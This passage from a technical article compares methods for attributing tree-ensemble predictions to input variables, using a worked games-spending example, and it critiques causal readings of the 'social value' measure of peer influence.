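With three variables on a path, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ. For example, suppose a tree adds 12 dollars only if messages, days and purchases all exceed their thresholds, as the player's do and the newcomer's don't. Each variable then contributes 12p² on average. The Shapley value is 4 for each variable, for a total of 12, while the Banzhaf value is 3 for each, for a total of 9. The sub-tree difference is 12 for each, for a total of 36.

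Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, argue for Banzhaf values, which measure the expected change in the prediction when a variable joins a random coalition of other variables. They find it hard to see why the order of the variables should matter, since a person who is "man, 40" is the same as one who is "40, man".

In tests on four data sets, the two methods gave nearly the same rankings. For three of the data sets, the 20 variables with the largest average absolute values came in the same order. In the rankings for individual cases, one swap among the top ten variables was enough, on average, to turn one method's ranking into the other's on three data sets. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also describes the rankings as often similar in practice.

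This is good evidence for using Banzhaf values to rank variables, but weaker evidence for using them to divide an amount of money, where the shares have to add up. Karczmarz and colleagues themselves cite the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, for which efficiency is clearly desirable.

### Crediting the threshold that the case crosses

Integrated gradients, a method developed for smooth models such as neural networks, moves in a straight line from the reference case to the explained input and adds up each variable's effect along the way. *TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) shows that this calculation also has an exact answer for trees, even though their outputs are flat between thresholds. At each threshold where the prediction jumps, the method assigns the whole jump to the variable being tested.

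Going from the newcomer to the player, messages rise from 0 to 6, days from 2 to 7 and purchases from 0 to 3, all at a steady rate:

| Part of the way | Threshold crossed | Change in prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 messages (tree 1) | 0 | None |
| 1/3 | 1 purchase (tree 3) | 4 | B |
| 3/5 | 5 days (tree 1) | 8 | A |
| 2/3 | 4 messages (tree 2) | 2 | S |

Crossing 2 messages changes nothing because the case is still inactive and doesn't reach the split on S. By the time the days exceed 5, the messages are already above 2, so tree 1's output jumps straight from 0 to 8. S gets 2 dollars, A gets 8 and B gets 4, which adds up to 14, but A gets the entire interaction.

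The order in which the straight path crosses the thresholds depends on how far the values lie beyond them. If the player had played on 17 days instead of 7, every tree would give the same output, and the Shapley values would stay at 5, 5 and 4. But on the straight path, the days would exceed 5 after only a fifth of the way, when the messages were still at 1.2. A would get 2 dollars, and S would get 6 from tree 1 and 2 from tree 2. Playing on more days would therefore move 6 dollars of credit from days to messages without changing the prediction. That seems hard to justify for a tree, which only tests which side of a threshold a value is on.

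With 17 days, S and B would both change the prediction exactly one third of the way along. They don't interact, so each can get credit for its own jump. Hentschel says there is no standard rule for tied variables that do interact, and suggests averaging over the orders in which they could cross.

He compared the method with TreeSHAP on a boosted model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, using 2,930 sales and 80 variables. The two methods' overall importance rankings had a correlation of 0.98, although a label in his figure gives 1.00. The attributions could still differ greatly for individual houses.

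The attributions from Hentschel's method also added up exactly to the gap, while the usual numerical approximation of integrated gradients, even with 1,000 steps, was off by a median of 86% of the gap. The reported speeds are unclear. A table lists 0.0082 seconds for his method and 2,764 seconds for the approximation, but according to the text, the approximation took about 2,700 times as long, which would put his method at about one second.

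### Reporting the interaction separately

Dividing an interaction always requires a rule, but an interaction can also be left undivided. The Shapley–Taylor index, for which Laberge and Pequignot adapt their algorithm, lists each variable's first-place contribution and gives interactions their own entries. In the example, it assigns 2 dollars to S, 2 to A, 4 to B and 6 to S and A together. These entries add up to 14 and show that messages and days matter mainly in combination.

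TreeHFD (Bénard, 2025, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*) also separates the interactions, but it compares the player with the whole population instead of a reference case. It splits the model into an average, a main effect for each variable and interactions, and it constrains the interactions so that they contain no main effects. In tree 1, the interaction must average zero among active players, among inactive players, and among players on each side of the threshold for messages.

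With the population shares from above, only one decomposition of tree 1 meets the condition:

| Players | Output of tree 1 | Average | Effect of A | Effect of S | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, more than 2 messages | 8 | 2.72 | 3.27 | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| Active, at most 2 messages | 2 | 2.72 | 3.27 | −1.04 | −2.95 |
| Inactive, more than 2 messages | 0 | 2.72 | −2.18 | 1.27 | −1.81 |
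| Inactive, at most 2 messages | 0 | 2.72 | −2.18 | −1.04 | 0.50 |

The explained player is in the top row. The interaction is now 0.74 dollars instead of 6 because the main effects already reflect how the tree behaves for typical players. The two numbers measure different things, so an analyst who reports "the interaction" has to specify which one they mean.

In practice the analyst has only a sample of cases, so TreeHFD estimates the components by least squares, one tree at a time. By default, it includes only interactions between pairs of variables. Bénard tested it on boosted models for nine public data sets, and with this restriction it left only 0.1% to 3% of the variance of the model's output unexplained.

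TreeHFD's components also overlapped less than those from an extension of TreeSHAP that reports interactions. Where he could measure it, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.90 for the TreeSHAP extension. TreeHFD enforces this separation by design, so the comparison favors it. Its main effects also varied much less between neighboring cases, which is a more practical advantage for explaining a single prediction.

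The computation TreeHFD requires grows exponentially with tree depth when there are many variables. For deep forests, Bénard suggests cutting off the lower splits before applying TreeHFD, so the explanation describes a simplified model.

### Speed with many reference cases

Explaining one input against one reference case takes almost no time with any of these methods. Computing time becomes a problem when an analyst explains many cases against a large background sample, because the shap package compares every explained case with every reference case.

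*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) avoids this with an algorithm called WOODELF. A leaf's contribution depends only on which tests along its path the explained case and the reference case each pass. The path to a leaf below two splits has four patterns of passed and failed tests, like the four kinds of reference player in tree 1. WOODELF counts once how many reference cases have each pattern, calculates the average contribution for every pattern an explained case could have, and then looks up the average for each explained case's pattern.

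They tested WOODELF on network traffic data with 3.0 million cases to explain and 4.9 million reference cases, which makes almost 15 trillion pairs. The model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with a depth of 6:

| Method | Time to compute all Shapley values |
|---|---|
| shap package | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP, on a graphics processor | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 44 minutes |
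| WOODELF, on an ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a graphics processor | 16 seconds |

Few analysts need millions of reference cases. If running time is proportional to their number, using 250 would reduce the 8 years to about three and a half hours, still for 3 million explained cases. Nadel and Wettenstein also report that the shap package used only the first 100 rows of a larger background sample, without warning. If the rows are in some order, such as by date, the first 100 may be a poor sample.

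WOODELF's preparation work triples with each extra level of tree depth, which makes it impractical beyond a depth of about 12. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this growth to slightly more than doubling. The contributions for all pairs of patterns form a large table, in which one quarter is always zero and another is the sum of the remaining two. The algorithm can therefore do two smaller multiplications instead of four, and do the same within each quarter. For trees of depth 12 on a fraud detection data set, the time fell from 58 minutes to under 2. On a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory, the new version handled depths up to 21, while the old one ran out of memory beyond 15.

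### Rounding errors in deep trees

Exact formulas can still give wrong answers on a computer if rounding errors build up. Most of the evidence on this concerns path-dependent TreeSHAP, which averages over absent variables using the training counts stored in each tree. According to Sarpong and Commey, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives different attributions from the interventional version whenever variables are correlated.

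On a health survey data set, Karczmarz and colleagues found that rounding errors in Shapley values could change the order of the ten most important variables, even in trees of depth 4. In an artificial example with very unbalanced trees, the errors overwhelmed the result at a depth of about 50. Banzhaf values had almost no rounding errors.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes Shapley values with the same stability. It calculates the average contribution at eight fixed values of p and combines the results in a weighted sum. In the example, one point is enough, because 2 + 6p is a straight line and its average is its value at p = 1/2. Eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different variables, and in the tests the results were as accurate as the number format allowed even for much longer paths. Standard TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

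Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu timed their method against TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models. On an ordinary processor, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast, with a median of 3.84. The gains were largest for big models. For one with 10,000 trees, explaining 1,000 cases took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. XGBoost's developers have merged the code for ordinary processors, so users of its built-in Shapley values get the new method automatically from the release after version 3.2.0.

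*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives an equivalent calculation, TreeGrad-Shap, in a different way. Linear TreeShap, a faster variant of TreeSHAP, had numerical errors up to 10¹⁵ times as large as TreeGrad-Shap's in the paper's comparison. Linear TreeShap solves a system of equations that magnifies small errors, by a factor that can exceed 100,000 at a depth of 20. An analyst can catch serious errors of this kind by checking that the shares add up to the gap.

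### When one difference is enough

Measured against the newcomer, the methods give these results:

| Method | S | A | B | S and A together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tree difference (joining last) | 8 | 8 | 4 | – | 20 |
| Joining first | 2 | 2 | 4 | – | 8 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 4 | – | 14 |
| Banzhaf value | 5 | 5 | 4 | – | 14 |
| Crossing sum | 2 | 8 | 4 | – | 14 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

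Every method gives B 4 dollars because B doesn't interact with any other variable, so a single difference is enough for B, whatever the question. An analyst can check whether a variable is like B by looking at the trees that split on it. If no path to a leaf has both an X or Z step for that variable and an X or Z step for another variable, the methods must agree.

A single difference for S is enough to answer the what-if question, with an answer of 8, but not to divide up the 14-dollar gap.

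The Shapley value can't replace the what-if calculation, because very different models can have the same shares. Each variable's share is 4 dollars for the tree that adds 12 dollars only when all three variables exceed their thresholds. The shares would be the same for three separate trees that each add 4 dollars for a different variable. Taking away the player's messages would lower the prediction by 12 dollars in the first model and by 4 in the second.

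Li and colleagues prove a related limit for models with more than three variables. Any attribution method with the linearity property can do no better than random guessing at some comparisons of how much groups of variables raise a prediction relative to the variables left out. Their alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, ranked variables better in most of their tests, but it lacks linearity, so its scores for an ensemble are not the sums of its scores for the trees.

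According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of 26 explanation methods, the Shapley value is the most complete summary of how a model works, but it is considerably slower to calculate than the fastest alternatives, and users can find it hard to interpret.

For shallow trees, an analyst can get both answers with little extra computation. If no path uses more than two variables, the procedure for the sub-tree difference needs to run only twice, once with the other variables at the player's values and once with them at the newcomer's. The average of the two results is the Shapley value. For S, the results are 8 and 2, so the Shapley value is 5.

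## Attributions that use the training counts stored in each tree

All the comparisons so far need a reference case or a background sample. A trained tree often contains a rough substitute, because many libraries store how many training cases reached each node (a split or leaf). An analyst can calculate the tree's average output at every node from these counts and the leaf values, then use the averages instead of reference cases.

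Suppose the games company trained the example model on 100 players. The following counts replace the percentages from earlier sections:

- 50 players have more than 5 days, and 20 of those 50 have more than 2 messages.
- 25 players have more than 4 messages.
- 50 players have more than 1 purchase.

In tree 1, the average output for the 50 active players is (20 × 8 + 30 × 2)/50 = 4.4. The inactive players get 0, so the average for all 100 is 2.2. Tree 2 averages 1.5 and tree 3 averages 2. With the constant of 10, the average prediction is 15.7, which leaves 25 − 15.7 = 9.3 dollars to explain.

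### Following the averages down the path

The simplest method follows the player's path through each tree and credits every change in the average to the variable that the split tests:

| Ensemble member | Averages along the path | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 2.2, then 4.4 after the split on A, then 8 after the split on S | A 2.2, S 3.6 |
| Tree 2 | 1.5, then 3 after the split on S | S 1.5 |
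| Tree 3 | 2, then 4 after the split on B | B 2.0 |

S gets 5.1 dollars, A gets 2.2 and B gets 2.0, which add up to 9.3.

Many people call this the Saabas method, after a 2014 blog post by Ando Saabas. The tabular-trees documentation page *tabular_trees.decompose_prediction* cites that post as its source. According to treeinterpreter's *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions*, the package expresses each prediction as a "bias" (15.7 here) plus one contribution per variable.

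The idea is older than the blog post. In *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013), Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues credit Kuzmin and colleagues with the version for numerical outcomes and extend it to classification, where the average at a node is the share of its training cases that belong to a given class. In their example, a forest of two trees distinguishes two species of iris. For one flower, the probability of the second species starts at 0.5. Sepal width raises it by 0.125 and petal length lowers it by 0.625, which gives 0.

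The sum matches the tree's vote exactly in that example because every leaf contains only one species. If a leaf contains both species and the tree votes for the more common one, the sum equals a species' share of the leaf instead of the tree's vote.

Boosted models need another adjustment, because a leaf's score is not always the average outcome of its training cases. In *Unpack Local Model Interpretation for GBDT*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) average the leaf scores up the tree, weighting each branch by its training count. The averages in the example were calculated the same way. Fang and colleagues used the method on a fraud detection model for the payment service Alipay. They also tried weighting both branches equally, but the top-ranked variables agreed better with a standard measure of predictive strength when the branches were weighted by count.

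### Why the credit depends on the order of the splits

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that the Saabas method calculates marginal contributions for a single order of joining, the order of the splits on the path. In tree 1, A always joins before S.

A different tree can represent the same rule with the splits reversed, first testing whether S is above 2, then testing on both sides whether A is above 5. To calculate its averages, the analyst needs to know how many inactive players have more than 2 messages. The original tree 1 doesn't store this count because it never tests messages for inactive players. Suppose 10 of the 50 inactive players have more than 2 messages. Then 30 players go right at the first split, and 20 of them are active, so their average is 20 × 8/30 = 5.33. On the explained player's path, the average rises from 2.2 to 5.33 and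 then to 8. S now gets 3.13 from this tree instead of 3.6, and A gets 2.67 instead of 2.2, although no prediction has changed.

The order of the splits can even reduce a variable's credit when the model starts to rely on it more. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use a risk score that is 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The tree tests fever first, so the average score for a patient with both symptoms goes from 20 to 40 after the fever split, then to 80 after the cough split, which gives fever a credit of 20 and cough a credit of 40.

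A second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in the second model, but its credit falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

The researchers also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the result of the Shapley calculation.

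In both trees, the first split gets less credit than the second. Lundberg and colleagues find this troubling because training tends to choose the most important variables first. The problem shrinks when an ensemble has many trees that split on the variables in different orders. Lundberg and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no variables, Saabas values equal SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with random splits. Real ensembles are finite, and their training algorithms choose splits for accuracy, so the orders don't balance out exactly.

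### How path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the counts

Path-dependent TreeSHAP keeps the stored counts but averages over all the orders. For each coalition K, it calculates a tree's output with this recursion:

```
VALUE(node, K):
    if node is a leaf:
        return the leaf's value
    if the split's variable is in K:
        return VALUE(the branch x takes, K)
    otherwise:
        p = share of the node's training cases that went left
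        return p * VALUE(left branch, K)
               + (1 - p) * VALUE(right branch, K)
```

For the explained player, tree 1 gives:

| Variables in the coalition | Value of tree 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| S | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| A | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 |
| S and A | 8 |

S adds 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 if it joins first and 8 − 4.4 = 3.6 if it joins after A, for an average of 2.7. A adds 2.2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins after S, for an average of 3.1. Tree 2 adds another 1.5 for S, and tree 3 adds 2.0 for B. The totals are 4.2 for S, 3.1 for A and 2.0 for B, which again add up to 9.3.

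Running the recursion separately for every coalition would take too long with many variables. The fast algorithm in the 2018 paper goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. The work per tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added variable. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 variables takes 0.08 seconds.

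### Why S gets 4.2 dollars instead of 8 or 5

The table compares the results for S and adds the interventional value with all 100 training players as reference cases:

| Calculation for S | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tree difference, compared with no messages | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Saabas | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Interventional, compared with the newcomer | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Interventional, compared with the 100 players | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
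| Path-dependent | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

The gap between 8 and 4.2 has two causes. First, the stored averages include players who already have many messages. With A and B at their actual values, comparing the player with these averages instead of with no messages reduces the difference from 8 to 5.1. This equals the Saabas value because S happens to come last on the path in tree 1. Second, the Shapley calculation includes the orders in which S joins before A. In those orders, S adds only 1.8 in tree 1, which lowers the total from 5.1 to 4.2.

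The choice of reference cases accounts for part of the gap between 5 and 4.2. Using the 100 players as the reference instead of the newcomer lowers the interventional value to 4.5, because a quarter of them reach the same leaf of tree 2 as the explained player.

The remaining 0.3 comes from how the two algorithms fill in missing values. If only A is in the coalition, the interventional algorithm draws messages from all 100 players. 30 of those players have more than 2 messages, so the value of tree 1 is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. The path-dependent algorithm uses the counts at the split on S, which only active players reach, and gets 4.4.

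Averaging only over active players resembles the conditional approach. But if S is in the coalition and A isn't, the recursion gives the active branch a weight of 50%, the share of active players among all players. The conditional approach would use the share among players with more than 2 messages, which is 20 out of 30, or 67%. In tree 1, the calculation is therefore marginal in this case but conditional when A is in the coalition and S isn't. If the root split on S instead of A, this would be reversed.

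*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem" and traces it to an implicit assumption that the splitting variables are independent of the others. Filom and colleagues show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the path-dependent values in general don't approach either the marginal or the conditional values, however large the training set is. If the variables are independent in the training data, the path-dependent and marginal values match.

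### Two trees with the same predictions

Path-dependent TreeSHAP averages over all orders in which the variables can join, but the result still depends on the order of the splits, because that order determines which counts the tree stores. In the reversed version of tree 1, S gets 5.2 dollars instead of 4.2, and A gets 2.1 instead of 3.1.

Filom and colleagues give an example in which the order reverses the ranking of two variables, X₁ and X₂. The output is 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, the output is 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. The cases are distributed as follows:

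| | X₁ negative | X₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ negative | 33% | 1% |
| X₂ positive | 27% | 39% |

One tree tests X₂ first and the other tests X₁ first, but they compute the same function. The two first splits leave almost the same variance within the groups, about 0.160 and 0.158, so a training algorithm that chooses splits by variance could easily build either tree, depending on small differences in the sample.

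The average output is 1.74. For the 27% of cases with a negative X₁ and a positive X₂, the output is 1, so there is a drop of 0.74 to explain:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests X₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests X₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

These values follow from the paper's parameters and its general Shapley formula. The paper's separate formula for the gap between the two variables has an extra factor of one half, which doesn't affect the ranking.

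The first tree attributes about twice as much of the drop to X₁ as to X₂, while the second attributes more to X₂. This reversal could matter to US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Two lenders whose models make identical decisions could give the same applicant different reasons.

The sub-tree difference can't vary in this way, because it depends only on the model's outputs for the actual case and the changed case, and two models that compute the same function give the same output for each. In the example by Filom and colleagues, making X₁ positive raises the output from 1 to 2 in both trees, and making X₂ negative raises it to 2.03 in both.

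The list of trees that split on a variable may differ between two such models. One might contain an extra tree whose split on S leads to equal leaves, but that tree would add zero to the difference. However, the analyst has to use the same reference value for both models, because a value taken from a tree's own thresholds or counts would make the result depend on the tree's shape again.

### Leaving the tree when a variable is missing

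In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) propose another way to handle missing variables, called "Eject". The calculation follows the case's path and stops at the first split on a variable outside the coalition. It then returns the value stored for that node instead of averaging over both branches.

With the node averages from the example, tree 1 has a value of 2.2 if the coalition contains neither S nor A. The value is still 2.2 with only S, because the calculation stops at the root, which splits on A. It is 4.4 with only A and 8 with both. S therefore adds nothing if it joins first and 3.6 if it joins after A, an average of 1.8 from tree 1. The totals for the whole model are 3.3 for S, 4.0 for A and 2.0 for B.

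The rule is meant to give no credit to variables that the model didn't use for the case in question. For example, Tree 1 sends a player with 6 messages who played on only 2 days straight to the leaf with 0, without testing messages. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still gives S a credit of 0.9 in this tree, because S raises the value from 2.2 to 4 when it joins before A. The eject rule, the Saabas method and the sub-tree difference all give S zero.

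Campbell and colleagues argue that a doctor explaining a risk score to a patient, or a lender explaining a decision to an applicant, needs this property. They tested the rule on a forest of 10,000 trees that used gene activity to predict disease-free survival after breast cancer surgery. TreeSHAP could assign a gene that played no part in a patient's prediction as much credit as it assigned genes on average.

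The objection to path-dependent TreeSHAP also applies here, because a tree's shape determines which variables a path uses. If the reversed version of tree 1 makes the prediction, the path for the player with 2 days begins with a split on S, and the eject rule gives S a credit of 0.47 for the same output of 0. For the original player, reversing the tree changes the total for S from 3.3 to 6.0 and the total for A from 4.0 to 1.3.

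Filom and colleagues construct a similar pair of trees, with two variables that divide the cases into four equal groups. The two splits are independent, so path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same answer for both trees. But the two variables' eject values swap when the order of the splits changes. In this respect, the eject rule is more sensitive to the tree's shape than path-dependent TreeSHAP, which it is meant to improve.

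The eject rule also isn't always faster than TreeSHAP. In tests with simple versions of both algorithms, TreeSHAP took 8.4 times as long as the eject rule on a health survey data set, but the eject rule took 5.6 times as long as TreeSHAP on the breast cancer data. The eject rule suits shallow trees best because the computation it needs can double with every additional variable on a path.

### What the stored counts are good for

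The main advantage of the stored counts is that an analyst can explain a prediction using only the model. This is why SHAP's documentation lists background data as optional for the path-dependent method. That helps when the training data are confidential or no longer available. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a background sample, although the training data then determine the background. Fang and colleagues, for example, kept all the reported frauds but only 1% of the normal transactions, so the averages in their trees describe a mix with a much higher proportion of fraud than Alipay's real transactions.

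The second advantage of using the stored counts is speed. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports how long several methods took to explain a 20-tree model's predictions for 8,000 cases. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds, while the interventional version in the shap package took 295 seconds with the same 8,000 cases as its background sample. The paper's own algorithm, FastPD, also uses a background sample but goes through it only once, and took 1.26 seconds. With FastPD or the WOODELF algorithm from the previous section, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid a background sample.

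The third argument is that these methods don't need the impossible combinations of values that the interventional approach can create. The Saabas method and the eject rule avoid them completely because they use only averages of training cases at nodes the explained case reached.

The advantage is smaller for path-dependent TreeSHAP. Suppose a tree first splits on sex and then tests pregnancy status only among women. When explaining a pregnant patient's prediction with a coalition that contains pregnancy status but not sex, the recursion weights the men's branch by the share of men in the training data. It weights the branches as if a pregnant patient were as likely to be a man as any other patient, although it never builds a record of a pregnant man.

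The practical effect of the distortion varies. In Campbell and colleagues' tests, path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP gave nearly identical results compared with the eject rule. Liu and colleagues found larger discrepancies. In their simulations with two variables and a correlation of only 0.3, path-dependent TreeSHAP's error relative to the model's true marginal values did not shrink as the data grew from 500 to 5,000 cases, whereas FastPD's error fell substantially.

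FastPD was also compared on 96 public data sets with an older path-dependent method by Jerome Friedman, which relies on the stored training counts. Each model was split into main effects and interactions, and the importance of each component was measured. In 33 of the data sets, Friedman's method differed from FastPD by more than 30% for at least one leading component. FastPD with a background sample of 100 cases differed that much from the full calculation in only 9. An analyst who has even 100 suitable cases may therefore do better to use them than to rely on the stored counts.

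Users may not notice which method they are running. According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. The tree explainer in shapiq, a newer Python package, also uses it unless the user selects the interventional mode and supplies reference data.

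## Reading the difference as a cause

The calculations so far describe how a model's output depends on S, but Chang devised the sub-tree difference for a more ambitious purpose, to measure how much people influence one another. On that reading, the player spends 8 dollars because of the messages, and the friends who sent them deserve the credit.

### Social value

Williams, Khan and colleagues proposed a measure called social value, which uses existing spending data to attribute spending to the spenders and to the people who probably caused it. A person's social value is their total influence on others, and their following value is the part of their own behavior that others caused.

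In Chang's formulation, the analyst trains a model to predict behavior from a social variable S and other variables X. The following value of person i, written Dᵢ, is the sub-tree difference for S with zero as the reference value. The analyst then divides it among the person's contacts in proportion to the strength of their ties:

social value of j = Σ Dᵢ × tᵢⱼ / Tᵢ, with the sum running over the contacts i of person j.

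Here tᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j, and Tᵢ is the total strength of all of i's ties. Suppose the explained player is Ana, who has two friends in the game, Ben and Cara, and that the number of messages measures the strength of a tie:

| Recipient | Messages received | Days played | Following value | Credit to Ana | Credit to Ben | Credit to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 from Ben, 2 from Cara | 7 | 8 | – | 5.33 | 2.67 |
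| Ben | 2 from Ana, 1 from Cara | 8 | 6 | 4.00 | – | 2.00 |
| Cara | 1 from Ana, 4 from Ben | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | – |
| Total | | | 16 | 4.40 | 6.93 | 4.67 |

Ben has the highest social value, at 6.93 dollars. The social values add up to the following values, because the formula only redistributes them.

An earlier version, described in the 2014 patent *Estimating value of user's social influence on other users* by Pathak, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, removes all of one user's data and predicts everyone else's behavior again. It multiplies the change in each person's probability of acting by the revenue from the action, then adds up the results. For Ana, removing Ben leaves 2 messages and lowers her predicted spending by 8 dollars, while removing Cara leaves 4 and lowers it by 2. These losses add up to 10 dollars, although removing both friends would lower the prediction by only 8. Dividing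 by ties avoids this double counting, but Cara's 2.67 dollars are then a convention and don't estimate what would happen without her.

### Evidence from games and social media

Williams and colleagues validated their approach on players of an online game, using anonymized data from the games company Wargaming. One of the researchers works there full time and another has consulted for it. The measure is still in use. In *The Ripple Is Real*, a workshop for game developers, Williams and Reszka (2026) connected it to campaigns in Wargaming's *World of Tanks*.

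Its promoters make strong claims. Williams told USC Today that his lab can tell, with a known level of certainty, which people caused others to do more or less of something. An article on the trade site Game Developer attributes between 5 and 70% of playing time and spending to social value. Spending records can show how accurate a model's spending forecasts are, but the forecasts can be equally accurate whether friends cause a player's spending or merely resemble the player.

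Researchers have also applied the algorithm to 531 Facebook accounts that spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. They connected two accounts if both had posted the same link from a set of 187. Random forests of 100 trees then predicted each account's engagement (reactions and comments) and shares in the next period. The forests explained 82% of the variance in engagement and 85% of the variance in shares.

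The researchers calculated that the network accounted for 61.55% of engagement and 26.06% of shares, but their abstract gives 23% for shares. According to their own totals, the 61.55% is the sum of all social values divided by the sum of social and nonsocial values (85,466 out of 138,855), though they describe it as a share of the variance in engagement.

The design also makes a causal reading difficult. If a link is popular, all the accounts that post it may get many reactions, and they will appear to influence one another even if none of them does. The researchers present the method as equivalent to a repeated experiment, like comparing parties that a particular friend attends with parties she misses. But the friend may choose the parties she expects to be good. The researchers concede that causal relationships "remain elusive" in their observational data.

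### When the difference is an effect

The 8 dollars is an effect only if the model's prediction at S = 0 matches what players like Ana would spend if nobody sent them messages. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, state two conditions for estimating effects that differ between people. Among people with the same measured characteristics, nothing unmeasured can affect both the treatment and the outcome. Every combination of those characteristics must also include some people with the treatment and some without it.

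If the second condition fails, the model has to extrapolate, and the usual measures of uncertainty may not reflect this. Künzel and colleagues tested this with data on 229,461 registered voters in Michigan, some of whom had received a letter saying that their neighbors would be told whether they voted. In a simulation based on these data, they put everyone aged 30 to 40 in the group without a letter. The 95% confidence intervals for this age group should have become extremely wide, but they were narrower than for other ages and contained the true effect much less often.

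The inputs that stay fixed must not be consequences of S. Suppose Ana would have played on only 4 days without the messages. Tree 1 would then give 0 instead of 2, lowering her predicted spending without the messages from 17 dollars to 15. The total effect would be 10 dollars, but the sub-tree difference of 8 leaves out the 2 dollars that come through days played. Holding a consequence fixed can also bias the estimate if something unmeasured affects both that consequence and spending.

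*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) lists two further assumptions, consistency and no interference. Consistency requires "no messages" to have one definite meaning. Blocking the chat function and losing all one's friends both set S to zero, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on spending. No interference means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is hard to assume when S measures social influence. If a message to Ana makes her write to Ben, changing only her count misses the effect on him.

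### An accurate model with the wrong difference

Suppose half the players are keen. Every keen player spends 20 dollars, and everyone else spends 12. Messages have no effect on spending, but 95% of keen players get more than 2 messages, compared with 5% of the others. The company records messages but not keenness.

Among players with more than 2 messages, average spending is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 12 = 19.6 dollars. Among the rest, it is 12.4 dollars. A model that predicts these averages explains 81% of the variance in spending, and no model could do better with messages alone. It predicts 7.2 dollars more for a player with 6 messages than for a player with none, although messages have no effect on spending.

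An experiment would reveal the mistake. If the company blocked messages for a random half of the players, both halves would contain equally many keen players, and players in each half would spend 16 dollars on average. More data would only make the estimate of 7.2 more precise. Testing the model on new players wouldn't reveal the mistake, because keenness and messages go together in the new data too.

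Adding variables helps only to the extent that they capture keenness. Suppose that 80% of keen players and 20% of the others play on more than 5 days, and that days and messages are otherwise unrelated. With days in the model, the difference for messages falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 dollars.

### Friends who are alike

In a social network, the common cause is often similarity, because similar people tend to form ties (homophily). The World Economic Forum (2015) gives the example of someone who buys the same T-shirt as a friend. The friend may have influenced the purchase, or the two may simply like the same design. If keen players befriend each other, Ben's social value includes money that Ana would have spent anyway.

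Timing is only limited evidence of influence. The patent describes a version that infers influence when someone buys after forming a relationship with an earlier buyer. This rules out a later purchase as the cause of an earlier one, but two friends with the same taste may buy a new item a day apart without either influencing the other.

The problem is smaller in data on people who didn't choose each other. Jo, Sunder and colleagues (2025) studied anonymous peers in a competitive online game on a South Korean platform. When the peers' spending rose by 10%, a player's own spending rose by 0.7%. The researchers conclude that this was mainly because players learned from others' purchases. The result suggests that peer effects can exist without friendship and be modest, but it isn't directly comparable with the shares of up to 70% for social value, since friends may well influence each other more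 than strangers do.

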